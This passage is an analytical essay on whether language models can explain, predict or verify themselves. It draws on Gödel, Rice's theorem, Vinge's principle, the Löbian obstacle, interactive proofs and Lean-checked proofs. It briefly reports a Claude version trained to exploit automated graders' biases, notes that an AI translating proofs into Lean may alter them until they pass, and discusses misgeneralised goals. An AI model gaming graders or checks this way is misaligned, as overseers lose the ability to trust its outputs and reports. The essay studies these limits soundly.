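Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, counts a language model as fully explained only if some set of human-readable rules completely describes its behaviour on all inputs. Cheng argues that no such rules exist, then considers whether the model could explain itself instead. The answer is no, by an argument that needs three premises:

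1. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, "a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself from within".
2. A large language model is such a system.
3. To explain itself, the model would have to describe itself fully.

Gödel's theorem is about what formal systems can prove, and it does not show that no system can fully explain itself. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. If the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, and is strong enough for basic arithmetic, then its language contains a sentence that it can neither prove nor disprove. (This is the modern form of the theorem, which Rosser strengthened.) Gödel's own example amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved that sentence, it could also check the proof and so prove that the sentence is provable, which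 contradicts the sentence. A consistent system therefore never proves the sentence, so the sentence is true.

Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove, but it doesn't stop the system from describing itself. The proof of the theorem depends on self-description. Gödel numbered every formula and proof so that statements about numbers could express exactly which proofs the system's rules allow.

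Gödel did see a related limit on self-description. *Physical unknowables* reports his remark that nobody can give a complete "epistemological description" of a language in that same language, because the language can't define which of its own sentences are true. That limit is absolute for the formal languages he had in mind, but an account of how a machine adds two numbers doesn't need a definition of truth covering every sentence.

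Cheng's second premise also looks doubtful. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies a Gödel-style theorem to AI models, and it requires a system to be coherent and able to encode statements about its own derivations. If a model can't do this, the question of whether it can derive its own limits is "not well-posed". Language models often assert something in one conversation and deny it in the next, so they don't obviously meet the consistency condition either.

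The third premise requires far more than most people want from an explanation. The claim that a professor's opinion made DeepSeek-R1 switch to Hohokam is empirical, so an experiment can test it. Explanations like this can be useful even if they are right in only 90% of cases. Gödel's theorem is about proof from axioms and doesn't apply to them. Even a system that the theorem does cover can prove every true statement of the form "this program, run on this input, stops with this output", because a record of the run serves as the proof. This includes statements about the computation behind any one answer.

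Other recent papers use Gödel's theorem more carefully. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), which treats incompleteness as an "engineering heuristic", notes that the theorem guarantees only that some questions stay undecided, not that those questions are numerous or interesting. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Gödel only as a historical analogy and states that its results don't follow from his.

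Cheng's main argument does not depend on Gödel. A complete set of readable rules would be an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and writing down if-then rules. Expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no set of rules can capture what language models do. But this history shows only that people couldn't write good enough rules that way. The weights and the arithmetic that uses them are already a complete set of rules, though not a readable one.

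Cheng mentions a more relevant result in passing, the "Complexity Gap Theorem" of 2025, under which any explanation significantly simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. Suppose the shortest program that behaves exactly like some model is a billion characters long. If a one-page explanation were precise enough to give the model's output on every input, a programmer could turn it into a much shorter program that does the same, which contradicts the assumption. So neither the model nor anyone else can write a short and complete explanation of a model this complex. A short explanation that is right about most inputs may still exist.

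### Rice's theorem and the cost of checking every input

An auditor may want to know whether any input would make a model do something, such as reveal a password. Rice's theorem, from 1951, seems to make this impossible to determine. It applies to properties of a program's behavior, not of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

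Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever reveals the password. For any program that has no access to the password, we could write a new one that runs the old one silently and then reveals the password. The new program would reveal it exactly when the old one finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that, so the checker can't exist.

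The theorem is about procedures that must work for arbitrary programs, which may run forever. A single network with inputs of limited length is much easier to check. It does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, and its context window limits how much it can read, so in principle an auditor could run every possible input and check the results. This is infeasible in practice because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

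A cleverer method might avoid trying every input, but Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that no method can be fast in every case. They studied encoders, networks that read a text and classify it, as a spam filter does. They asked how hard it is to decide whether a given encoder accepts any input at all:

- **Idealised encoders**, which calculate with unlimited precision, make the problem undecidable. It stays undecidable even if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.
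- **A limit on input length** makes it decidable for any encoder, but NP-complete at best, which means that every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case.
- **Numbers with a fixed count of bits**, as on real hardware, make it decidable for inputs of any length. But the worst-case time must grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem.

Many explanations implicitly raise the same question. For example, "These three words are enough to get a message marked as spam" is true only if no message containing them gets through. The results of Sälzer and colleagues concern the worst case, though, so a particular network may be much easier to analyse. They also don't rule out methods that sometimes return no answer.

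An agent with tools, external memory and no time limit is closer to the arbitrary programs that Rice's theorem covers, and whether it will ever take a given action may be undecidable. Limiting its steps and memory makes the question decidable again, but answering it takes no less computation. This doesn't affect most requests for an explanation, which concern one answer to one prompt.

### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

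Self-prediction runs into a limit that doesn't depend on anything being infinite. Let F be any program that reads another program's code and forecasts whether its output will be 0 or 1. Now build a program D that works like this:

1. D obtains its own code, which the recursion theorem makes possible.
2. D runs F on that code and gets a forecast of its own output.
3. D outputs the other number.

D outputs 1 if F forecasts 0, and 0 if F forecasts 1. If F never finishes, D doesn't either, and F has made no forecast. So F fails to predict D even though it has D's complete code. The same argument applies if F is the part of D that D uses to predict itself.

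*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves a version of this limit for predictors with a guaranteed time limit. For every such predictor, there is an experiment that runs the predictor on a description of the experiment and then produces the opposite of the forecast. This works only if the experiment can run the predictor to the end. A program that has to answer before the forecast is ready can't use it, and a predictor with enough time can run the program to see what it does.

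Philosophers made similar arguments in the debate on free will. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes three that Karl Popper made in 1950. In two of them, which resemble the argument from size, Popper claims that a physical predictor can't describe its own describing and can't hold enough information about itself. In the other, which uses Gödel, he suggests that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it will then have. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better predictor could refuse mathematical questions and print an error message, which would be perfectly predictable. They add that Popper himself seems not to have been fully convinced by his case.

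Donald MacKay made a different argument in a 1960 paper in *Mind*, and gave a version of it in a lecture. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1959) imagines a scientist who can describe your brain exactly and shows you the description. If it concerns your breathing, the excitement of reading it may change your breathing, but the scientist can allow for that and write one that will be correct once you have read it. If it concerns the part of your brain that takes in the description, MacKay thinks the scientist can't allow for the change, because believing the description would make it out of date. He concludes that the description isn't "the truth", since you would be wrong to believe it, and that your decision is "logically indeterminate" for you even if your brain is a machine.

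Rummens and Cuypers reduce the paradox to two equations. Let *P* be a forecast and *A* the action it is about, each of them 0 or 1. The forecast succeeds if *P* = *A*. Someone who sees the forecast and always defies it makes *A* = not-*P*. Together these give *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution. The action can still be determined, and an observer outside the system, whose forecast has no effect on it, can predict the action. If the predictor always says 0 when it is stuck, everyone, including the predictor, can work out that the action will be 1, but the predictor can't say so without making it false. Rummens and Cuypers argue that MacKay was wrong to require a true prediction to stay true whether or not anyone reveals or believes it, because a prediction that affects what it predicts can't be expected to meet that requirement.

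MacKay's claim that the scientist can never allow for a forecast's effect is also too strong. The forecaster has to solve *P* = *f*(*P*), where *f* gives the action that follows each forecast. If the person always goes along with forecasts, every forecast is right. Rummens and Cuypers regard such cases as exceptional, but that seems too pessimistic when the forecast is a probability. Suppose that telling a model it will say yes with probability *p* changes the probability to 0.8 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of about 0.53 is then correct. As long as the response changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast is always correct.

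Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, reduces the problem to the question "Is the answer about to be displayed 'no'?" A machine that has to reply yes or no will be wrong either way. But if someone asks it what answer is about to be displayed, it can't be wrong. Ismael argues that extra information or computing power doesn't help, because the forecast is itself one of the causes of the event.

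Approximate self-knowledge is possible in principle even for questions like these. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) discusses logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about their own probabilities, and improve over time. If such an algorithm's probability for a statement is between two bounds and not too close to either, the algorithm becomes nearly certain that it is between them. The required distance from the bounds can shrink towards zero over time. For the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 0.5", the algorithm's probability approaches 0.5. Logical inductors are far too slow for practical use.

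Most self-explanation avoids the paradox. An account of why a model gave an answer comes too late to change that answer. Forecasts of future behaviour usually avoid it too, provided the model doesn't see them when it acts. The models in Mayne and colleagues' tests of decision boundaries didn't see their forecasts when they acted, so their failures were not logically inevitable.

### Which limits are absolute

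Three of these limits hold however powerful the system is. A part of a machine cannot record every state the whole machine might be in. An explanation much simpler than a model cannot be right about all of the model's behaviour. A forecast cannot be right about a program that reads the forecast and does the opposite. Only the second limit is likely to matter much for language models, and it applies equally to explanations from outside experts.

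Questions about everything a finite network might do have answers, but finding them may take more time or memory than anyone has. Rice's theorem strictly applies only when there is no bound on what the system can do. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to empirical explanations, and the claim that a system can't contain its own description is false for programs.

None of these limits explains Haiku's mistake about how it added 36 and 59. Lindsey's team described the two paths behind its answer in a few sentences, and Haiku could have written the same description if it had had access to the same information.

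## Can a system predict or simulate a more capable one?

Logic sets the same limits whether the explainer is more or less capable than its target. But people increasingly rely on systems that outperform them at particular tasks, and they want to predict what those systems will do. According to one well-known argument, such predictions are impossible.

### Vinge's principle

The argument is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who once submitted a story about something like an artificially amplified human mind. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes the start of the editor's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

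Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the idea more exactly. In any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997:

1. Suppose you could predict the exact move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. In your own games, you could then work out what Deep Blue would do in your place, and do that.
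3. You would play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. You don't play that well, so you can't predict all its moves.

The argument rules out perfect prediction, but it does not rule out being right most of the time. A club player can predict many of a grandmaster's moves, because some positions have only one sensible reply. But a player who predicted nine moves in ten would still miss four in a 40-move game, and one bad move can lose the game.

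The second step works only where knowing the right choice is enough to make it. Someone who could predict every shot a tennis champion would play still couldn't hit those shots. Most of what a language model does is more like chess, where knowing the move is enough to play it, because anyone who knew what the model would write could write the same thing. The prediction also has to be ready before the player's time runs out.

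The third step is sound, but it has no use in a very simple game. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so there is no stronger player whose moves might surprise them.

### Running the code by hand

A reader commenting on Arbital's page objects that a person with the program and enough paper could work through Deep Blue's calculations and get its exact move. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and over 1,100 years to reproduce a three-minute move.

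Vinge's principle is therefore about what a predictor can do in limited time. Anyone with a language model's files can run a copy, and if they fix the random choices, the copy should write what the original would have written. This prediction is exact, but it takes as much computation as running the original and covers only the prompts somebody tries. It also needn't give the person any understanding, just as someone could do Deep Blue's arithmetic by hand for a whole game without getting better at chess.

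A predictor can sometimes take a shortcut. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million, one at a time. Anyone who knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can get the answer, 500,000,500,000, long before the program does. But no shortcut works for every program. Under the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time.

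The proof adds a time limit to the program that does the opposite of its forecast. For a given limit, a program D reads another program's code, runs that program on that same code for up to the limit, and outputs the opposite of any answer it gets. D takes somewhat longer than the limit because it also has to keep track of the time. No program that always finishes within the limit can match D on every input, because the two disagree when given that program's code. So no general forecaster can always get a program's answer in much less time than the program takes.

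The theorem guarantees that some programs have no shortcut, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue or any particular language model is one of them. It concerns how running time grows as inputs get longer, so strictly it doesn't apply to a single network with a fixed input length. More computing power doesn't guarantee an accurate description either. In Li and colleagues' tests, a Llama model with 70 billion weights described the features of an 8-billion-weight Llama less accurately than the smaller model did.

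### The predictor and the avoider

Prediction gets harder when the target is trying to prevent it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a person whose strongest wish is to do something other than what a predictor expects, as a card player might. The defiant program in the diagonal argument had to run its forecaster. Scriven's avoider is never told the forecast, and works it out like this:

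1. The avoider knows all the information the predictor is using, and has time to draw the same conclusions from it.
2. If the information implies that the avoider will choose a certain option, the avoider can work this out too.
3. The avoider then chooses a different option.
4. So the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction at all.

Keeping the forecast secret therefore doesn't help. Nor does predicting that the avoider will do the opposite of the first forecast, because the avoider can copy that reasoning too. An onlooker can say that the avoider won't choose the predicted option, but with a hundred options this rules out only one. Scriven does note, however, that an avoider with *n* options can falsify at most *n* − 1 different predictions, so if there are two options and two predictors disagree, one of them must be right.

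Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found that this argument has a hidden premise, that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough time to finish. The predictor needs enough time because otherwise its failure shows only that it was too slow, and the avoider needs enough time to copy the predictor's work.

Suppose the avoider can calculate for ten hours and the predictor needs eleven to work through everything the avoider might do in that time. A predictor with eleven hours will finish, and the avoider can't copy eleven hours of work in ten. If the avoider gets twelve hours instead, it can copy that work, but the predictor then needs more than twelve hours to follow the avoider. Each can have enough time to beat a given opponent, but it doesn't follow that both can have enough time against each other. Lewis and Richardson argue that Scriven's case depends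 on confusing these two claims. An avoider with no time limit would escape this objection, but if the predictor had no limit either, the two might calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that this is possible even in principle.

Dorst argues in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the predictor can fail even when its measurements are good enough. Someone could build a contrary device that tolerates small errors, for example by turning on a green light whenever a lever is within a certain range. Rough measurements would then be enough to predict the device if nobody fed it the prediction. For a language model, measurement isn't the problem, because a developer has the exact weights and the exact prompt.

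Lewis and Richardson accept a weaker conclusion, that for every predictor there is some avoider it can't predict. This is still a problem for a weaker party trying to predict a stronger one, since the stronger one can usually calculate more. But the avoider also needs a motive to avoid prediction, and it needs the predictor's information. Scriven himself allows that a predictor may succeed by using facts that the avoider doesn't know the predictor has. An auditor whose test the model has never seen is in roughly that position.

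### Can equals model each other?

Two equally capable systems have a similar problem even if neither has a time limit. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

Suppose both players are deterministic programs with access to each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running that code, each simulation will start another, and neither program will finish. They can't both predict perfectly by another method either. If the first player is going to choose heads, the second will foresee this and choose tails, but the first will foresee that and choose tails as well.

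Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this problem with an imaginary device, called a reflective oracle, that both players can consult. In computer science, an oracle answers a certain kind of question without computing the answer. A reflective oracle answers questions like "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is higher than *p* and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random.

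The random answers remove the contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so its probability of outputting 1 is exactly 0.5 and a random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can handle all such questions at once. They also prove that players who use it to choose their best action will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

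In Matching Pennies, each player then knows that the other will choose heads with probability 0.5. This model of the opponent is perfect, but it doesn't help either player win. So equally capable systems can model each other consistently if they predict probabilities instead of definite choices, at least when they have access to an oracle. Real systems have to compute their answers, so they still face the limits on time.

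### Knowing who will win

It is often possible to predict the result of a stronger player's moves without predicting the moves. Chess players have Elo ratings, numbers that go up when they win and down when they lose. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games. Someone who doesn't know how a knight moves could make this forecast.

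Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for this combination of less confidence about a system's actions and more confidence about where they will lead. Its entry shows that the confidence about results doesn't come from predicting individual actions. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. In any position, you have the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

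The difference is clearest when a move surprises you. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you should suspect it has found something you missed, and expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered. You draw opposite conclusions because you believe Deep Blue chooses its moves to win.

The rating forecast depends on the same belief, because a rating measures how well a player does when trying to win. If a grandmaster has taken a bribe to lose, the figure of 0.91 is badly wrong, and the grandmaster's skill only makes it easier to pass the loss off as genuine.

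With an AI system, people are often trying to find out what its goal is. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on AI safety, agree that nobody needs to predict a system's every output, but argue that assuming its goal begs the question. If "goal" is a summary of how the system behaves, then knowing the goal already requires predicting the behaviour. If the system learned its goal in training, it may have learned the wrong one. In their example, a robot trained to find a red square in a maze might instead have learned to like red and start painting the floor. Developers also don't currently know how to write a goal directly into a system that learns from data.

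A good record of predictions doesn't prove that the explanation behind them is right either. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to please automated graders. Someone who saw its helpful answers might have concluded that it wanted to help, and would have predicted it well wherever the graders preferred helpful answers. Wanting to help and wanting to please the graders lead to different behaviour only where a grader has a bias to exploit.

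We can know some things about a system without knowing its goal. Arbital suggests that if we found an alien machine containing superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried power efficiently even if we didn't know what the power was for. In the same way, we might predict that a capable system will acquire useful resources, but not whether we would like what it did with them.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue, more ambitiously, that no simple procedure could predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent system will act safely. If one existed, the system could run it on itself and learn the result of its own deliberation in advance, which they think is impossible. They concede that the argument doesn't rule out highly probable predictions, since people often know without much thought that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

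Even the claim about certainty seems too broad. A chess program can predict with certainty, before it starts searching, that it will make a legal move, because it considers no others. A developer could guarantee that a system was safe in the same way if safety were as easy to define and build in as legality is in chess, but nobody knows how to do that for a language model.

### Approving a successor

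Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it without knowing what moves it would play against Kasparov. They knew how it searched for moves, which gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and would search effectively. In the entry *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky uses that term for judging a system's design without foreseeing its exact actions. People also reason this way about themselves. A chess player who decides to think for another minute expects the extra thought to help without yet knowing what it will be.

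The problem is more serious when an AI system designs its own successor. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compares a military drone with an AI general running a whole war. Existing methods could verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general has to invent strategies that its designer wouldn't have thought of, so the designer can't check them all beforehand. Any guarantee has to apply to all the general's actions, as in "whatever action it takes, it will first have established that the action is safe".

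Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, studied this problem using agents that act on formal proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that the most straightforward version runs into what they call the Löbian obstacle:

1. A parent agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe.
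2. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same system T, but can find more proofs.
3. It can't list the successor's actions in advance, so it has to argue that the successor will act only on proofs of safety, and that whatever T proves safe really is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, from 1955, T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T can prove anyway.
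5. The parent therefore can't establish in T that T's proofs of safety can be trusted in general. It would have to prove each action safe separately, which means knowing what the actions will be.

If an agent's formal system T included the assumption, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it, T could prove anything, including that 0 equals 1. An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but that successor can then trust only one whose system is weaker still.

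The obstacle rules out one kind of proof, but it leaves open whether a system can have other good reasons to trust one that reasons as it does. People rely on arithmetic without a proof that it is consistent, and they judge colleagues by their past work. MIRI's *New report* (2015) grants that real agents probably won't base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Soares and Fallenstein respond that many of the same difficulties arise in early forms of probabilistic logic, though researchers have found partial solutions in simplified models.

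*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) offers a more limited guarantee. It describes a system that can change its own rules only if a small, trusted checker accepts a proof for each change. In one example, the system is a programming language, and each change must preserve the results of existing valid programs. The checker accepts a rule that makes "2 3 4", which previously meant nothing, multiply the numbers to give 24, but it rejects a rule that would double every numerical result. Nobody has to trust whoever proposed the change, so a language model could write both the change and the proof. But someone still has to decide what the proof must show, and it is much easier to specify that old programs still work than that the new system is safe.

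### What a short account leaves out

Suppose a strong chess program moves a rook, and someone correctly explains that the move takes control of an open file, a column with no pawns on it. By Vinge's principle, an explanation this simple can't be enough to predict the program's choice in every similar position, so it must leave out something that affects the choice. The same is true of any explanation simple enough to use during a game.

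Whether the omission matters depends on how the reader uses the explanation. It is probably harmless to a spectator who wants to follow the game. But a student might move a rook to an open file in the next game, where one pawn stands a square further forward, and lose the rook because of a reply that the program had checked for but that was missing from the explanation.

Some excellent chess moves can be explained briefly with almost nothing left out. If a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in three moves, a few lines can cover every possible reply, and a player who would never have found the sacrifice can follow them. In other positions, a chess program chooses a move because it came out slightly ahead across millions of possible continuations, with no single continuation deciding the choice. Saying that the move "controls the centre" may be true, but it omits most of why the program chose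 it.

An explanation from a more capable AI system could leave out harmless details or important ones, and a reader may not be able to tell which from the text. Suppose a system recommends a supplier and truthfully says that the supplier has the lowest prices. If the recommendation also depended on a guess that the next-cheapest supplier was about to go bankrupt, the buyer would want to know, because the guess might be wrong. An omission like this matters if the buyer would have decided differently with the missing information, but the buyer can't judge that from the explanation alone. Asking the system for the rest will help only if it can report what influenced its choice.

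## Can a weaker party check what it could not have worked out?

By Vinge's principle, a club player can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves, but can confirm that a position is checkmate. Many problems are easier to check than to solve. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid takes only a minute or two, because you just make sure that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works.

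NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, whether or not anyone knows a quick way to find one. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding can also be much harder than checking in research. In 2019 Hao Huang found a very short proof of the sensitivity conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Scott Aaronson estimated that finding the proof was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder than understanding it.

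A party that can't simulate a more capable one may still be able to check its claims, depending on the claim. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed Sudoku, but someone who claims that a puzzle has no solution can't prove it just by showing a grid.

### Proving that two graphs differ

A graph here is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other, so someone can prove they are the same by writing down the relabelling. Proving that they differ looks much harder, because it means showing that no relabelling works, and 50 points allow about 3 × 10⁶⁴ of them.

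In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to prove it by conversation. The prover can tell the two graphs apart, and the verifier can't:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, then relabels its points at random.
2. The verifier shows the shuffled graph to the prover and asks which of the two it came from.
3. If the answer doesn't match the coin, the verifier rejects the claim.
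4. They repeat this 20 times, with a new toss and a new shuffle each time.

If the graphs differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled graph gives no information about the coin toss, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is (½)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

The verifier doesn't need to be clever, but it must keep the coin toss secret. In the concept-injection experiments, the researcher similarly knows which concept, if any, is in the activations, and the model has to report it. Both designs have a similar limit, since the verifier becomes almost certain that the graphs differ without learning how they differ, and naming an injected concept doesn't show how the model identified it.

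### How a false total gives itself away

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that the problems with an interactive proof, a conversation like this one, are exactly those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In this result, known as IP = PSPACE, the verifier may use random choices but has to work in polynomial time. One problem in PSPACE is deciding who wins a board game with perfect play, on a board of any size, if the rules limit the number of moves. A strong enough player could therefore convince a weak one that a position is won, even though the weak player couldn't have worked it out.

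The proof builds on a method by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan for checking a total without adding it up. Take the formula f(*x*, *y*) = 1 + *x* + 2*xy*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the total is 8. Suppose a dishonest prover says that it is 9:

1. The verifier asks for the total over *y* as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 2 + 4*x*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, which would expose the lie. The prover sends 2 + 5*x* instead, whose values add up to 9.
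2. The verifier picks a random number from 1 to 1,000 for *x*, say 10. The prover's formula gives 52 and the true one gives 42, so the prover now has to defend the false claim that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) is 52.
3. The verifier asks for f(10, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The true formula is 11 + 20*y*. The prover sends 11 + 30*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 52.
4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 7, and calculates f(10, 7) directly. The answer is 151, but the prover's formula gives 221.

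Two different straight lines cross at most once, so in each round the verifier has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the point where they cross, which would let the prover's false claim pass. With 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ values to add up, but the verifier would need only 100 rounds, one calculation at the end, and a larger range of random numbers.

This works because each lie forces the prover to tell another, until one concerns something the verifier can calculate. Ordinary prose lacks this property, since a false sentence in an explanation can appear among true ones without contradicting any of them. Shamir's theorem also assumes an exactly stated question. It allows the prover unlimited time, so it doesn't guarantee that any real system could act as the prover.

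### Mathematics that a computer has checked

AI systems now produce proofs that most mathematicians could not have found, and these are often checked with Lean, a language for writing proofs. Its small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The result implies that, for most random strings of bits, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about the string with exponentially fewer looks at it than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and Lean accepted it.

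Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein had announced a 19-page proof of the same conjecture. Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked "very approachable and clear", but it turned out to be wrong, and checking it in Lean would have exposed the faulty step.

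Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is meant to state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the two-line version is false. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, since Lean would accept the proof.

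Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, the proof ran to 13 million lines, and the mathematician behind Xena needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check it. A correct statement of the theorem takes only a few lines. But other statements are much longer. For an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, someone would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main result. (OpenAI had not said that it did.)

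A correct formal statement can still miss the question people cared about. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can give infinite speeds. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof relies on a specially designed outside force. The official statement of the million-dollar problem allows such a force, but most experts were interested in fluids without one, and for them the main question is still open.

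The proof that Lean checks can also differ from the one that people read. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result does not correspond to the written one. An AI system translating an argument into Lean can change it until Lean accepts it, so the certificate supports the theorem but does not establish that the written proof is correct. The same problem would arise if a model explained itself in English and then produced a formal version for checking, because a reader who saw only the English would have to trust that the two matched.

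Some mathematicians object that a checked proof isn't yet knowledge. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that people have to read, criticise and absorb a theorem before the community can count it as known. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false statement.

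These objections seem weak when the question is whether a theorem is true, because a program that checks every step is better evidence than most people's reading of a long proof. The objections carry more weight when the aim is to understand something. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote that almost all of the proofs, including those with certificates, had apparently not yet been understood by any human. Someone who asks a model to explain itself usually wants that kind of understanding, which a certificate alone won't provide.

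### Turning an explanation of weights into a proof

A network's weights and arithmetic are exact, so statements about what it does can be proved mathematically. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to test explanations. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

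The network attends more to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attended to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets far more attention than 31 but only about 3.4 times as much as 49.

To prove how accurate a network is without any explanation, one can run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. An explanation allows shortcuts. For example, the researchers showed that if a network is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from them. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst. The networks' real accuracy averaged 99.9%:

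| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | 34 million (2²⁵) | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million (2²¹) | 70.2% |

The shortest proofs lose so much accuracy because the explanation is only roughly right. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

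In the method *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, researchers turn an explanation of a model into a program that takes the model's weights and returns a worst-case bound on its performance. Gross and colleagues prove that the bound is valid for any weights, so a wrong explanation produces a poor bound but not a false one. The explanation can therefore come from anyone, including the model itself, and nobody has to trust its author.

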